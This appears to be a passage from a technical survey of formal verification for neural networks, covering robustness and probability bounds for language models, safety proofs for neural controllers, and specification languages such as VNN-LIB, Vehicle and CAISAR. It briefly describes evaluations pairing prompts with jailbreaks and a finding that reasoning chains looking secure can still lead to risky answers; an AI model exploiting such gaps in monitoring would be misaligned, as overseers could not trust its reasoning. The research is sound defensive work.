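Real models run with a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so the undecidability result does not apply to them directly. However, they have too many possible prompts to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. The theorems concern only the worst case, as does the NP-completeness of ReLU verification, and they still allow verifiers that are sound but incomplete.

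The largest models with published results differ greatly between kinds of guarantee.

| What the guarantee covers | Largest model |
| --- | --- |
| A text classifier's decision, for small changes to the word vectors of one sentence | TinyBERT, a compressed language model with tens of millions of parameters at most |
| The output of one attention head at a time | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters |
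| Accuracy over all possible inputs | A one-layer transformer with about 8,300 parameters |
| The probability of a bad response to one prompt | Llama-3.3-70B, 70 billion parameters |
| The share of risky prompts in a distribution, with a stated confidence | Llama-3.3-70B, though simple sampling works for a model of any size |

### Robustness proofs for small transformers

Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT. For each of 1,400 tasks, they looked for the largest ε at which they could prove that the classification stays the same. On most tasks their bounds were more precise than those of the established method, but their method was somewhat slower.

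Ataei computed certificates for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each certificate bounds what one head adds to the model's internal state, given the vectors that enter the head. These bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. They do not guarantee anything about the text that GPT-2 writes, because chaining such bounds through the model's twelve layers would be a separate problem.

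The shape of the input region can matter as much as the verifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on sets of five paraphrases. The bounds were too loose to tell the heads apart when the region allowed every vector to move by 0.002 in any direction, but fitting the region to the paraphrases made the difference between the heads visible.

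Memory also limits what can be verified. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split verification across two GPUs. When they divided the whole calculation, peak memory on each GPU fell by half, but the bounds became useless for deeper networks. When they divided only the stored weights, the bounds stayed identical and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

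Dividing the weights does not help once the verifier starts to branch, because the α values need far more memory than the weights. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the α values took up about 1.5 gigabytes. The only transformer in these experiments was a vision model with about 75,000 parameters. It ran correctly, using about a gigabyte on each processor for 0.3 megabytes of weights, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin report no completed proof for it. Dividing the weights alone will therefore not make complete verification possible for large language models.

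### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Robustness proofs cover a small region around one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements about every input by first using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's learned algorithm from its weights. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The transformers learned a simple algorithm in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

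There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A second proof exploits the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a bound for the rest. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%.

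Proofs that rely on still more of the explanation need about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guarantees only about 70% accuracy. The explanation leaves out small, noise-like terms in each part of the network, and a proof has to assume that these terms combine in the worst possible way. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy drops to almost zero, although the noise does little harm in the real network. Gross and colleagues regard this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle, and it would presumably get worse with more layers.

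Researchers have since used the approach mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up papers, describes compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is. A good explanation allows a short proof with a tight bound. This measure is useful for interpretability research even if nobody ever writes such a proof for a large model.

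### Bounding the probability of a bad response

The guarantees that scale to models with 70 billion parameters each apply to a single prompt and don't analyse the network's internals. One run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) uses this to bound the probability that a response passes an oracle's check.

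Suppose the check forbids email addresses, and the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. After A, the model stops with probability 0.9, so this acceptable response has probability 0.54. After B, it writes an address and stops with probability 0.5, so this unacceptable response has probability 0.15. The remaining 0.31 is unexplored. After a few runs of the model, the probability of passing is therefore known to be between 0.54 and 0.85. More runs can only narrow this range. BEAVER always continues from the most probable unfinished text, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all responses above a given probability in fewer runs.

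The BEAVER evaluation covered five models, with 300 prompts for each task. Most of the prompts paired a request with an adversarial instruction meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt is called risky if the probability of passing is below 90% and safe otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER could prove risky or safe.

| Model | Insecure code: risky | Insecure code: safe | Toxic text: risky | Toxic text: safe |
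| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 54 | 142 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 281 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 262 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 93 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 279 | 1 |

A verifier that samples responses and adds up their probabilities is also sound, but it proved 34 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B on toxic text, while BEAVER proved 279. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

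A prompt labelled "safe" here may still produce toxic text one time in ten, so the label is weak. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of texts to explore grows quickly with length. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it unless the developer releases them.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for much rarer failures. They search the same tree of responses, but follow the branches where the model's internal state most resembles its state during harmful responses. The result is sound even if this resemblance is a poor guide, because the total probability of the harmful responses found is always a lower bound on the probability of harm. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, they proved a harm probability of at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response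 in 2.4 million. Random sampling, also limited to 1,000 tokens, found no harmful response.

A lower bound on harm can prove that a model is unsafe, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. The bound can also be wrong if the oracle, which judges whether each response is harmful, makes mistakes. In another test, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it named any of three software tools. They therefore counted one response that warned that hacking is illegal and then named a general-purpose networking package.

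### Proofs about one prompt and statistics about many

A bound from BEAVER is a deterministic proof, so repeating the calculation gives the same result. For each of the 279 risky prompts, the bound proves that Llama-3.3-70B, with these weights and its unadjusted token probabilities, has more than a 10% chance of failing the toxicity check within 32 tokens. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new proof.

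A statistical certificate bounds how often a model fails across a distribution of prompts by testing a random sample. If 300 prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution produce no failures, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence that at most 1.2% of prompts in the distribution fail. This means that over many repetitions of the procedure, the stated range would miss the true failure rate at most one time in 20. The certificate does not show that any particular untested prompt is safe, and an attacker can search for prompts that fail rather than drawing them at random.

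Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two methods. They prove bounds for each of 300 prompts, then apply Clopper–Pearson to the number of risky ones. For insecure code, this gives 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. The distribution pairs 32 programming tasks with adversarial instructions, so the figure does not describe ordinary programmers' requests.

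Averages over prompts can also hide large differences. *Lumos* (2025) reports certified bounds for Qwen3-4B on ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (instructions meant to defeat a model's safety training). The probability of a safe response was at most 21% for three of the prompts and at least 54% for the other seven.

Other methods estimate the probability of rare failures without certifying a bound on it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the original produces harmful text. This needs fewer samples than ordinary testing, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that the estimate's accuracy is not guaranteed.

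Wadhwa and colleagues also applied BEAVER to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. People often judge these models by reading the chain. For two models, they sampled 50 chains for each of ten programming prompts and bounded the probability of an insecure answer after each chain. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to a provably risky answer.

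## Proofs about a network inside a control loop

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, because each command changes what the sensors measure next. A crash can result from a series of commands that each look reasonable, so a safety proof has to cover the whole loop of sensor, network and physics.

Let x(t) be the state of the system at step t, such as a car's position and speed. The network f reads the state and chooses a command. A function g, which models the physical part of the system (the plant), then gives the next state:

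x(t+1) = g(x(t), f(x(t))).

Repeating this from one starting state produces a trajectory. The usual safety property is that no trajectory from a given starting set ever enters a given unsafe set.

For example, suppose a cart has to stop one metre from a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres, and in each step it moves forward by the network's output. Suppose the network outputs exactly (d − 1)/2, half the distance left to the stopping point. The next distance is then d − (d − 1)/2 = (d + 1)/2. The cart starts between 9 and 11 metres from the wall, and the unsafe set is d < 0, where the cart has hit the wall. The cart never reaches the unsafe set, because d shrinks towards 1.

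### Enclosing every trajectory

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every step computed.

In the first step, d is between 9 and 11, so the network's output is between 4 and 5. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately computes a next distance between 9 − 5 = 4 and 11 − 4 = 7, but the true range is 5 to 6.

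| Step | True range of d | Enclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 3.5 | 1 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 2.25 | −1.25 to 5.5 |

The true range halves in width with each step, while the enclosure widens by 50%. By step 3 the enclosure contains negative distances, so the verifier cannot rule out a collision that is impossible.

Linear relaxation avoids the problem here, but it is not exact for most real networks, and the equations of motion usually contain products and sines. Each step therefore adds some error, and the next step starts from a set that is already too large. Real plants move continuously between commands, so the tools must also enclose the solutions of differential equations.

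Verifiers can split the starting set into smaller boxes, but the computation needed grows quickly. With the crude bounds above, each additional step requires boxes that are a third narrower. With six state variables that all behaved like d, each additional step would require about 11 times as many boxes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also bounds several steps as one function, which preserves links between the steps, and works backwards from the unsafe set to find the states that could lead to it.

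The guarantee still holds only up to the last time step the proof covers. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such proofs typically cover seconds, whereas cruise control has to be safe for a trip of any length.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate can replace this step-by-step calculation with conditions on a single step. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and has to satisfy three conditions:

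- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B is also at least 0 in the next state.

By induction, B never becomes negative on a trajectory from the starting set, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. For the cart, B(d) = d works. It is positive at the start and negative beyond the wall, and if d ≥ 0 then (d + 1)/2 ≥ 0.5. This proves that the cart never hits the wall, however long it runs, without using a growing enclosure.

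A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. It is a function V that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with every step. For the cart, V(d) = (d − 1)² works, because each step divides it by four.

Finding such functions by hand is hard for complicated plants, so researchers train a second network to be the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner samples states and trains the network with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions. A verifier then checks whether the conditions hold for all states. If it finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its training data and trains the network again.

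Suppose the learner first proposes B(d) = d − 5 for the cart. This satisfies the first two conditions, but the verifier finds a counterexample at d = 6, where B is 1. The next distance is 3.5, where B is −1.5. After retraining, the learner might propose B(d) = d − 0.5. Whenever d ≥ 0.5, the next distance is at least 0.75, so the verifier accepts the new candidate. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the guarantee comes only from the final check.

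*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run this check with a verifier for ordinary networks. It combines the controller, the plant model and the certificate into one function and bounds that function over a box of states. A Lyapunov function V cannot decrease at the target, so the method allows a small tolerance. In one example, the verifier must prove that V at the next state is below 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, which means that V decreases whenever it is above 10⁻⁵. This shows that the system gets very close to the target, but not that it reaches it exactly.

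Another gap in a proof over a box is that a trajectory could leave the box and lose the guarantee. Engineers therefore look inside the box for a region V(x) ≤ ρ that no trajectory leaves. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) finds a large such region by bisection on ρ. For each value, a fast attack searches for a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN attempts a proof only if the attack finds none.

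Checking the certificate is the bottleneck, because many earlier methods use SMT solvers, which scale poorly with the size of the certificate network. In continuous time, the third condition also involves B's rate of change, so the verifier has to bound the network's gradient. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear relaxation to gradients in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. A gradient is a product of the layers' derivatives, so their method has to bound products of unknowns, as verifiers do for attention. They report that it handles larger certificate networks than SMT solvers can.

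Their certificates are control barrier functions, which guarantee less than the barrier function above. They show that in every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted command keeps the system safe, but not that a particular controller chooses that command. The vehicle therefore also needs a component that enforces the choice.

A certificate removes the time limit on the safety guarantee, but most of these methods still require a complete model of the plant, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes.

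### Deriving the condition from a proof about the plant

For some plants, engineers have already proved which commands are safe. Teuber and colleagues reuse such proofs, written in differential dynamic logic. This logic describes hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its proofs can cover unlimited time even when the differential equations have no closed-form solution.

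The running example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Engineers use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide if every command obeys a control envelope, a set of rules that permits several commands in each state. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations if certain constraints hold. The proof is about this envelope rather than any particular controller, and it relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout.

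For example, a car that closes the gap at speed v and can brake at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop closing it, so the invariant could be that the gap is larger than v²/(2b). With v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s², this distance is 10 metres. If the network chooses a command once per second, holding the current speed uses up another 10 metres before the next decision. The car may therefore hold its speed if the gap is more than 20 metres, but it has to brake if the gap is 15 metres.

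In every state that satisfies the invariant, the network must choose a command that the envelope permits. This condition contains no differential equations or time steps, so a network verifier can check it without modelling the car's motion. If the check succeeds, the original safety proof also applies to the car with the network in control.

The condition is usually nonlinear (the example contains v²), while standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues approximate the nonlinear constraints with linear pieces and pass those to a standard verifier. The approximation can produce false counterexamples, but a ReLU network is linear in a region around each counterexample, so an SMT solver can check the exact constraint there without encoding the whole network.

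They tested the method on VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its networks have 270 ReLUs each, and the previous advice determines which one is used. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the advice was first to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and both networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

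The method works only for plants that already have a proven envelope. It also has to check the network over the entire invariant, which is much harder than checking a small region around one input. Local robustness verifiers can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, whereas the largest network for which Teuber and colleagues completed a proof had 270.

### The 2026 competition for control loops

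ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools for physical systems, has a category for control loops with neural networks. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report that four reachability tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks that year. The organisers do not rank the tools.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
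| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Three tools proved every case |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| VerticalCAS, eight cases | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | Three proofs, five violations |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three tools proved it, immrax found a violation |
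| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One proof, one violation |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | Both proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | 10 s | Proof only for a smaller starting set |
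| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Proof only for lower starting speeds |

At least one tool settled every tested case in ten of the benchmarks. The original VerticalCAS specification allows the pilot to respond to advice in several ways, but the tools used a fixed rule for the pilot's response, so their proofs are weaker than the specification requires.

CartPole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has 500 steps. CORA completed the proof after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

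Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on docking to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that rises with distance. The starting set probably matters too. At its nearest corner, the speed limit is about 0.403 m/s and the highest starting speed is about 0.396 m/s, so even a slightly oversized enclosure violates the limit. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting speeds, the tool completed the proof under the same specification.

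Run times also vary widely with the tool and with how the controller was trained. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. For the robot, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds for one trained with sets of states instead of single states.

The pendulum results disagree because the tools verified different loops. In the benchmark, the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next, and the controller is provably correct. immrax can only model a network that reacts continuously, and in that model the same controller is incorrect because the pendulum arrives too late. For attitude control, the published immrax results contradict each other, since the results table lists a violation but the text describes a proof.

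*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and little changed in 2026. NNV did not return, and the other four tools solved essentially the same cases. The clearest improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for one double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers each have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP.

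### When the sensor is a camera

All of these benchmarks give the network numbers such as distance and speed. A network that drives from camera images receives h(x, ξ) instead, where h is the camera and ξ stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as weather and lighting. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = g(x(t), f(h(x(t), ξ))).

Engineers can write down g from physics, but nobody has a formula for h. A proof that allowed every possible image would be sound but useless, because it would have to cover pictures of an empty road when someone is standing on it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) observes that most arrays of pixel values are not photographs of anything, so even defining the set of inputs is hard. It uses simulation to search for failures instead of attempting a proof.

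A different approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft that must stay on a runway while taxiing. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel image. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with a few inputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

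Akinwande and colleagues applied this approach to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells undecided when the control loop included a generator of greyscale images. Their procedure decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs came from working backwards from the crash.

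Most of these crashes would happen with any controller. The benchmark car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By this arithmetic, it cannot stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own generator, whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so each proof covers a stated range of those conditions. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proofs for 4,677 cells and had found a crash in 3,498. Another 1,825 remained undecided, nearly all because the procedure had not yet reached them.

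To obtain these results, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based vision network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. In a separate test that gave each network ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average error in estimating distance of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

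The larger problem is that the generator may not match the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on 32-by-32-pixel images from a driving simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. If a real camera produces an image that the generator cannot, the proof does not cover it. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise objects that earlier work with image generators and laser-scanner models did not account for the difference between the model and real data.

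Engineers can also leave images out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception error. Suppose the cart's camera overestimates the distance by e metres. The network then outputs (d + e − 1)/2, and the next distance is (d + 1 − e)/2. As long as e is never more than 1, d stays at or above zero and the cart does not hit the wall. This proof about the cart is complete, but it assumes a limit on the camera's error that nobody has proved.

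*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li et al., 2025) proposes specifications of this kind for self-driving cars, such as a maximum error of 0.1 metres after combining data from several sensors. It would check these components with tests, run-time monitors and an analysis of how errors spread. Such a limit is difficult to monitor at run time because the true distance is unknown. A monitor can detect that two sensors disagree, but it may miss an error that they share.

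## Languages for stating what a network must do

An engineer might require a self-driving car to steer back before it reaches the edge of the road. To check this with a network verifier, the engineer must translate it into inequalities about the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers usually rescale these values before training, so they are no longer in metres or degrees. If the translation is wrong, the verifier may give a valid proof of a property the engineer did not intend.

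*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) works through this translation for a small example. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each step, a network reads the car's current and previous positions relative to the centre line and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, even though the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres and the wind speed can shift by up to one metre per step.

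Some arithmetic gives a condition on the network that is enough to guarantee this. Let x be the current reading and y the previous one. If the car kept moving as before, its next position would be about 2x − y, and the network's output c changes this to c + 2x − y. Sensor errors can put the prediction off by 0.75 metres, because the error in x counts twice, and a shift in the wind can add another metre. The edge is three metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 metres for the network:

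if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

But before the network receives x and y, ordinary code converts each reading from metres with the formula (x + 4)/8, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes 0 to 1. The converted readings are x₀ and x₁. The verifier must show that when both are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c is always above 2.75 and below 5.25. An expert on cars could check the condition in metres, but would struggle to recognise it in this form.

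### The embedding gap

The full safety proof for the car has three parts:

1. If the controller satisfies the condition in metres, the car stays on the road.
2. If a network satisfies the condition on converted readings, then the conversion code and the network together satisfy the condition in metres.
3. The trained network satisfies the condition on converted readings.

A proof assistant works well for the first part and a network verifier for the third, but neither is suited to the second. Network verifiers cannot analyze arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant someone would have to write out the converted condition by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Proof assistants cannot handle the third part either, since the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons.

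Conversion can also introduce meaningless inputs. If a network receives "no" as 0.0 and "yes" as 1.0, a verifier could check the two cases separately, but this becomes very slow when the network has many such inputs. Engineers therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1. This is an over-approximation, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) attribute five problems, including the embedding gap, to a lack of good language design. They argue that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages that connect a verifier to everything around it. The last column compares four tools.

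| Challenge | What goes wrong | Tools with a partial solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigorous semantics | The standard formats for queries and networks lack exact definitions | Vehicle, CAISAR |
| Embedding gap | Engineers reason in physical units, verifiers in converted numbers | Vehicle |
| Implementation gap | The running network rounds its numbers and may differ from the verified file | CAISAR, Marabou |
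| Proof certificates | Users have to trust a large, complicated verifier | Marabou |
| Support for training | Networks often fail to learn a property from data alone | Vehicle |

α,β-CROWN, the fourth tool, addresses none of the five, although it wins the verification competitions. The comparison is not independent, as Cordeiro and colleagues include developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou. But the faults they describe in the standard query format are easy to confirm.

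### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

VNN-COMP uses the VNN-LIB format for its properties. A query in version 1.0 is a list of inequalities about variables such as X_0 for the first input and Y_0 for the first output. The network is in a separate file in ONNX format. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies the inequalities, so users have to negate the property by hand. Every pixel also needs its own bounds, so local robustness, which takes one line of mathematics to define, takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

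Version 1.0 can refer to only one evaluation of one network, so it cannot directly express the fairness property from the first section, which compares the decisions for two loan applicants.

The earlier version of VNN-LIB was also ambiguous. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier version had no formal grammar, so verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Users could not specify the type of number. Networks normally run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. No document defined the mathematical problem that a query represents, so nobody could prove that a verifier solved it correctly.

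*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. A query now starts by declaring each network, with the number type and dimensions of its inputs and outputs. For the loan example, the user declares a network and a second network marked as equal to it. The assertions then require the two applicants to match in everything except gender and the two decisions to differ. If no inputs satisfy these assertions, the network is fair in this sense. Because the two networks are declared equal, the verifier can reuse bounds from one for the other. Users can also constrain hidden layers, or compare two networks with the same structure but different weights.

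The new type rules reject a query that compares a 16-bit number with a 32-bit one. A formal semantics defines the meaning of every well-typed query. Given the network files, a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues also wrote these definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that they are consistent.

One part of the definition is still missing because ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence without a formula. A working group has been developing a definition for part of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore lists what a network format has to supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes. Until someone supplies these, a query has no exact meaning, and two verifiers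 could interpret the same network differently even if they interpret the query the same way.

Version 2.0 also lets users declare numbers as "real", which allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may then be wrong for the network when it runs, but they did not want to exclude existing verifiers. The option makes the assumption visible in the query, though it doesn't make those verifiers more reliable.

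### Vehicle

VNN-LIB specifications are still written as the verifier's inequalities. Vehicle lets the engineer write the condition in metres, together with the conversion formula, and translates it for three other kinds of tool. Its types can include the size of a vector, so the compiler rejects a specification that refers to the third entry of a two-entry vector before any verification starts.

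To verify a network, Vehicle translates the specification into queries for Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. It rearranges the conversion formula to x = 8x₀ − 4 and substitutes this into the condition. The car example needs two queries, one for each end of the range that c + 2x − y must stay within. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. For a network that always outputs 0, Marabou might return x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.5, which Vehicle would report as a current reading of 2 metres and a previous reading of 0. At that speed, the car would be 4 metres from the centre after the next step, and off the road.

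For the proof about the whole car, Vehicle exports the verified condition to Agda as a statement that other proofs can use. Daggitt and colleagues prove by induction that the car stays on the road for every permitted sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. Agda does not contain the network and cannot check Marabou's result, so it relies on a record that Vehicle stores with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file changes. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Vehicle verifies the new network.

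The third translation produces a loss function for training. Without a tool like Vehicle, engineers write the property separately for training, verification and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the three versions agree. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification even for simple robustness properties. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that Vehicle's translations to loss functions and to verifier queries are sound, but they have not proved this for the export to Agda.

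Vehicle makes specifications easier to write but cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot. It rejects specifications that contain nonlinear constraints or mix "for every" with "there exists". It also treats the network's numbers as exact. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example and say Vehicle is hard to apply to images or language, where no clear specification exists.

### From a formula to a loss

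Training by gradient descent requires a number that decreases as the network improves, but a logical formula is only true or false. A differentiable logic translates the formula into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. One simple translation turns a ≤ b into max(0, a − b) and "and" into addition. For the car, let q = c + 2x − y. Ignoring the difference between < and ≤, the loss is

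max(0, q − 1.25) + max(0, −1.25 − q).

Suppose x = 2 and y = 1, so that 2x − y = 3. If the network outputs −1, q is 2 and the loss is 0.75. If it outputs −1.7, q is 1.3 and the loss is 0.05. If it outputs −2, q is 1 and the loss is 0. The first two outputs both violate the condition, but the second has a smaller loss, so gradient descent moves the output in the right direction.

Vehicle supports five differentiable logics, which differ in details such as how they translate "and". Gödel logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and translates "and" as the smaller of the two degrees. If the degrees are 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.2, and raising the second degree does not change it. Multiplying the degrees instead gives 0.18, which rises when either degree rises.

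Training computes the loss only on samples, so a low loss does not prove that the property holds for every input. Suppose training produces a controller with c = −1.6x + y. Then q = 0.4x, and the condition fails only when x is at least 3.125 metres from the centre. For readings drawn uniformly from the permitted range, the average loss is about 0.001, and a batch of 20 readings has a 46% chance of zero loss. A verifier would still find the violation at x = 3.25, where q is 1.3.

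The average loss is small here because violations are rare. The largest loss over all readings is 0.05, about 50 times the average, and the property holds only if the largest loss is zero. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) describes Capucci's recent proposal to translate "for every" into a p-mean, a kind of average that moves towards the maximum as p grows. She considers it promising, but finding a translation that is both logically correct and suitable for gradient descent remains an open problem. Certified training offers stronger guarantees, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it usually supports only a limited range of properties.

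The same controller also shows that a system can fail the check and still be safe. The condition allows for the worst combination of readings and sensor errors, but some combinations cannot occur. The sensor can read 3.25 only if the car is at the edge and the error points outwards, and then the car is closer to the centre than the network's prediction assumes. A direct calculation shows that a car starting at rest in the centre never gets more than 2.75 metres from it. An engineer who sees the counterexample can retrain the network or look for a less strict condition.

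### CAISAR

CAISAR, developed at the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), also lets users write specifications at a higher level. Its language is based on WhyML, a language for verifying software. As in Vehicle, users can define a property once and apply it to every image in a dataset.

CAISAR's main advantage is that it works with many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and nnenum, while Vehicle connects to far fewer tools. According to the announcement *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, adding another verifier that reads VNN-LIB requires changing only two small files. But CAISAR's types cannot include the size of a vector, and it does not generate a training loss or connect the result to a proof about the whole system. CAISAR is therefore more useful for checking a finished network with several verifiers, and Vehicle for a proof about the car.

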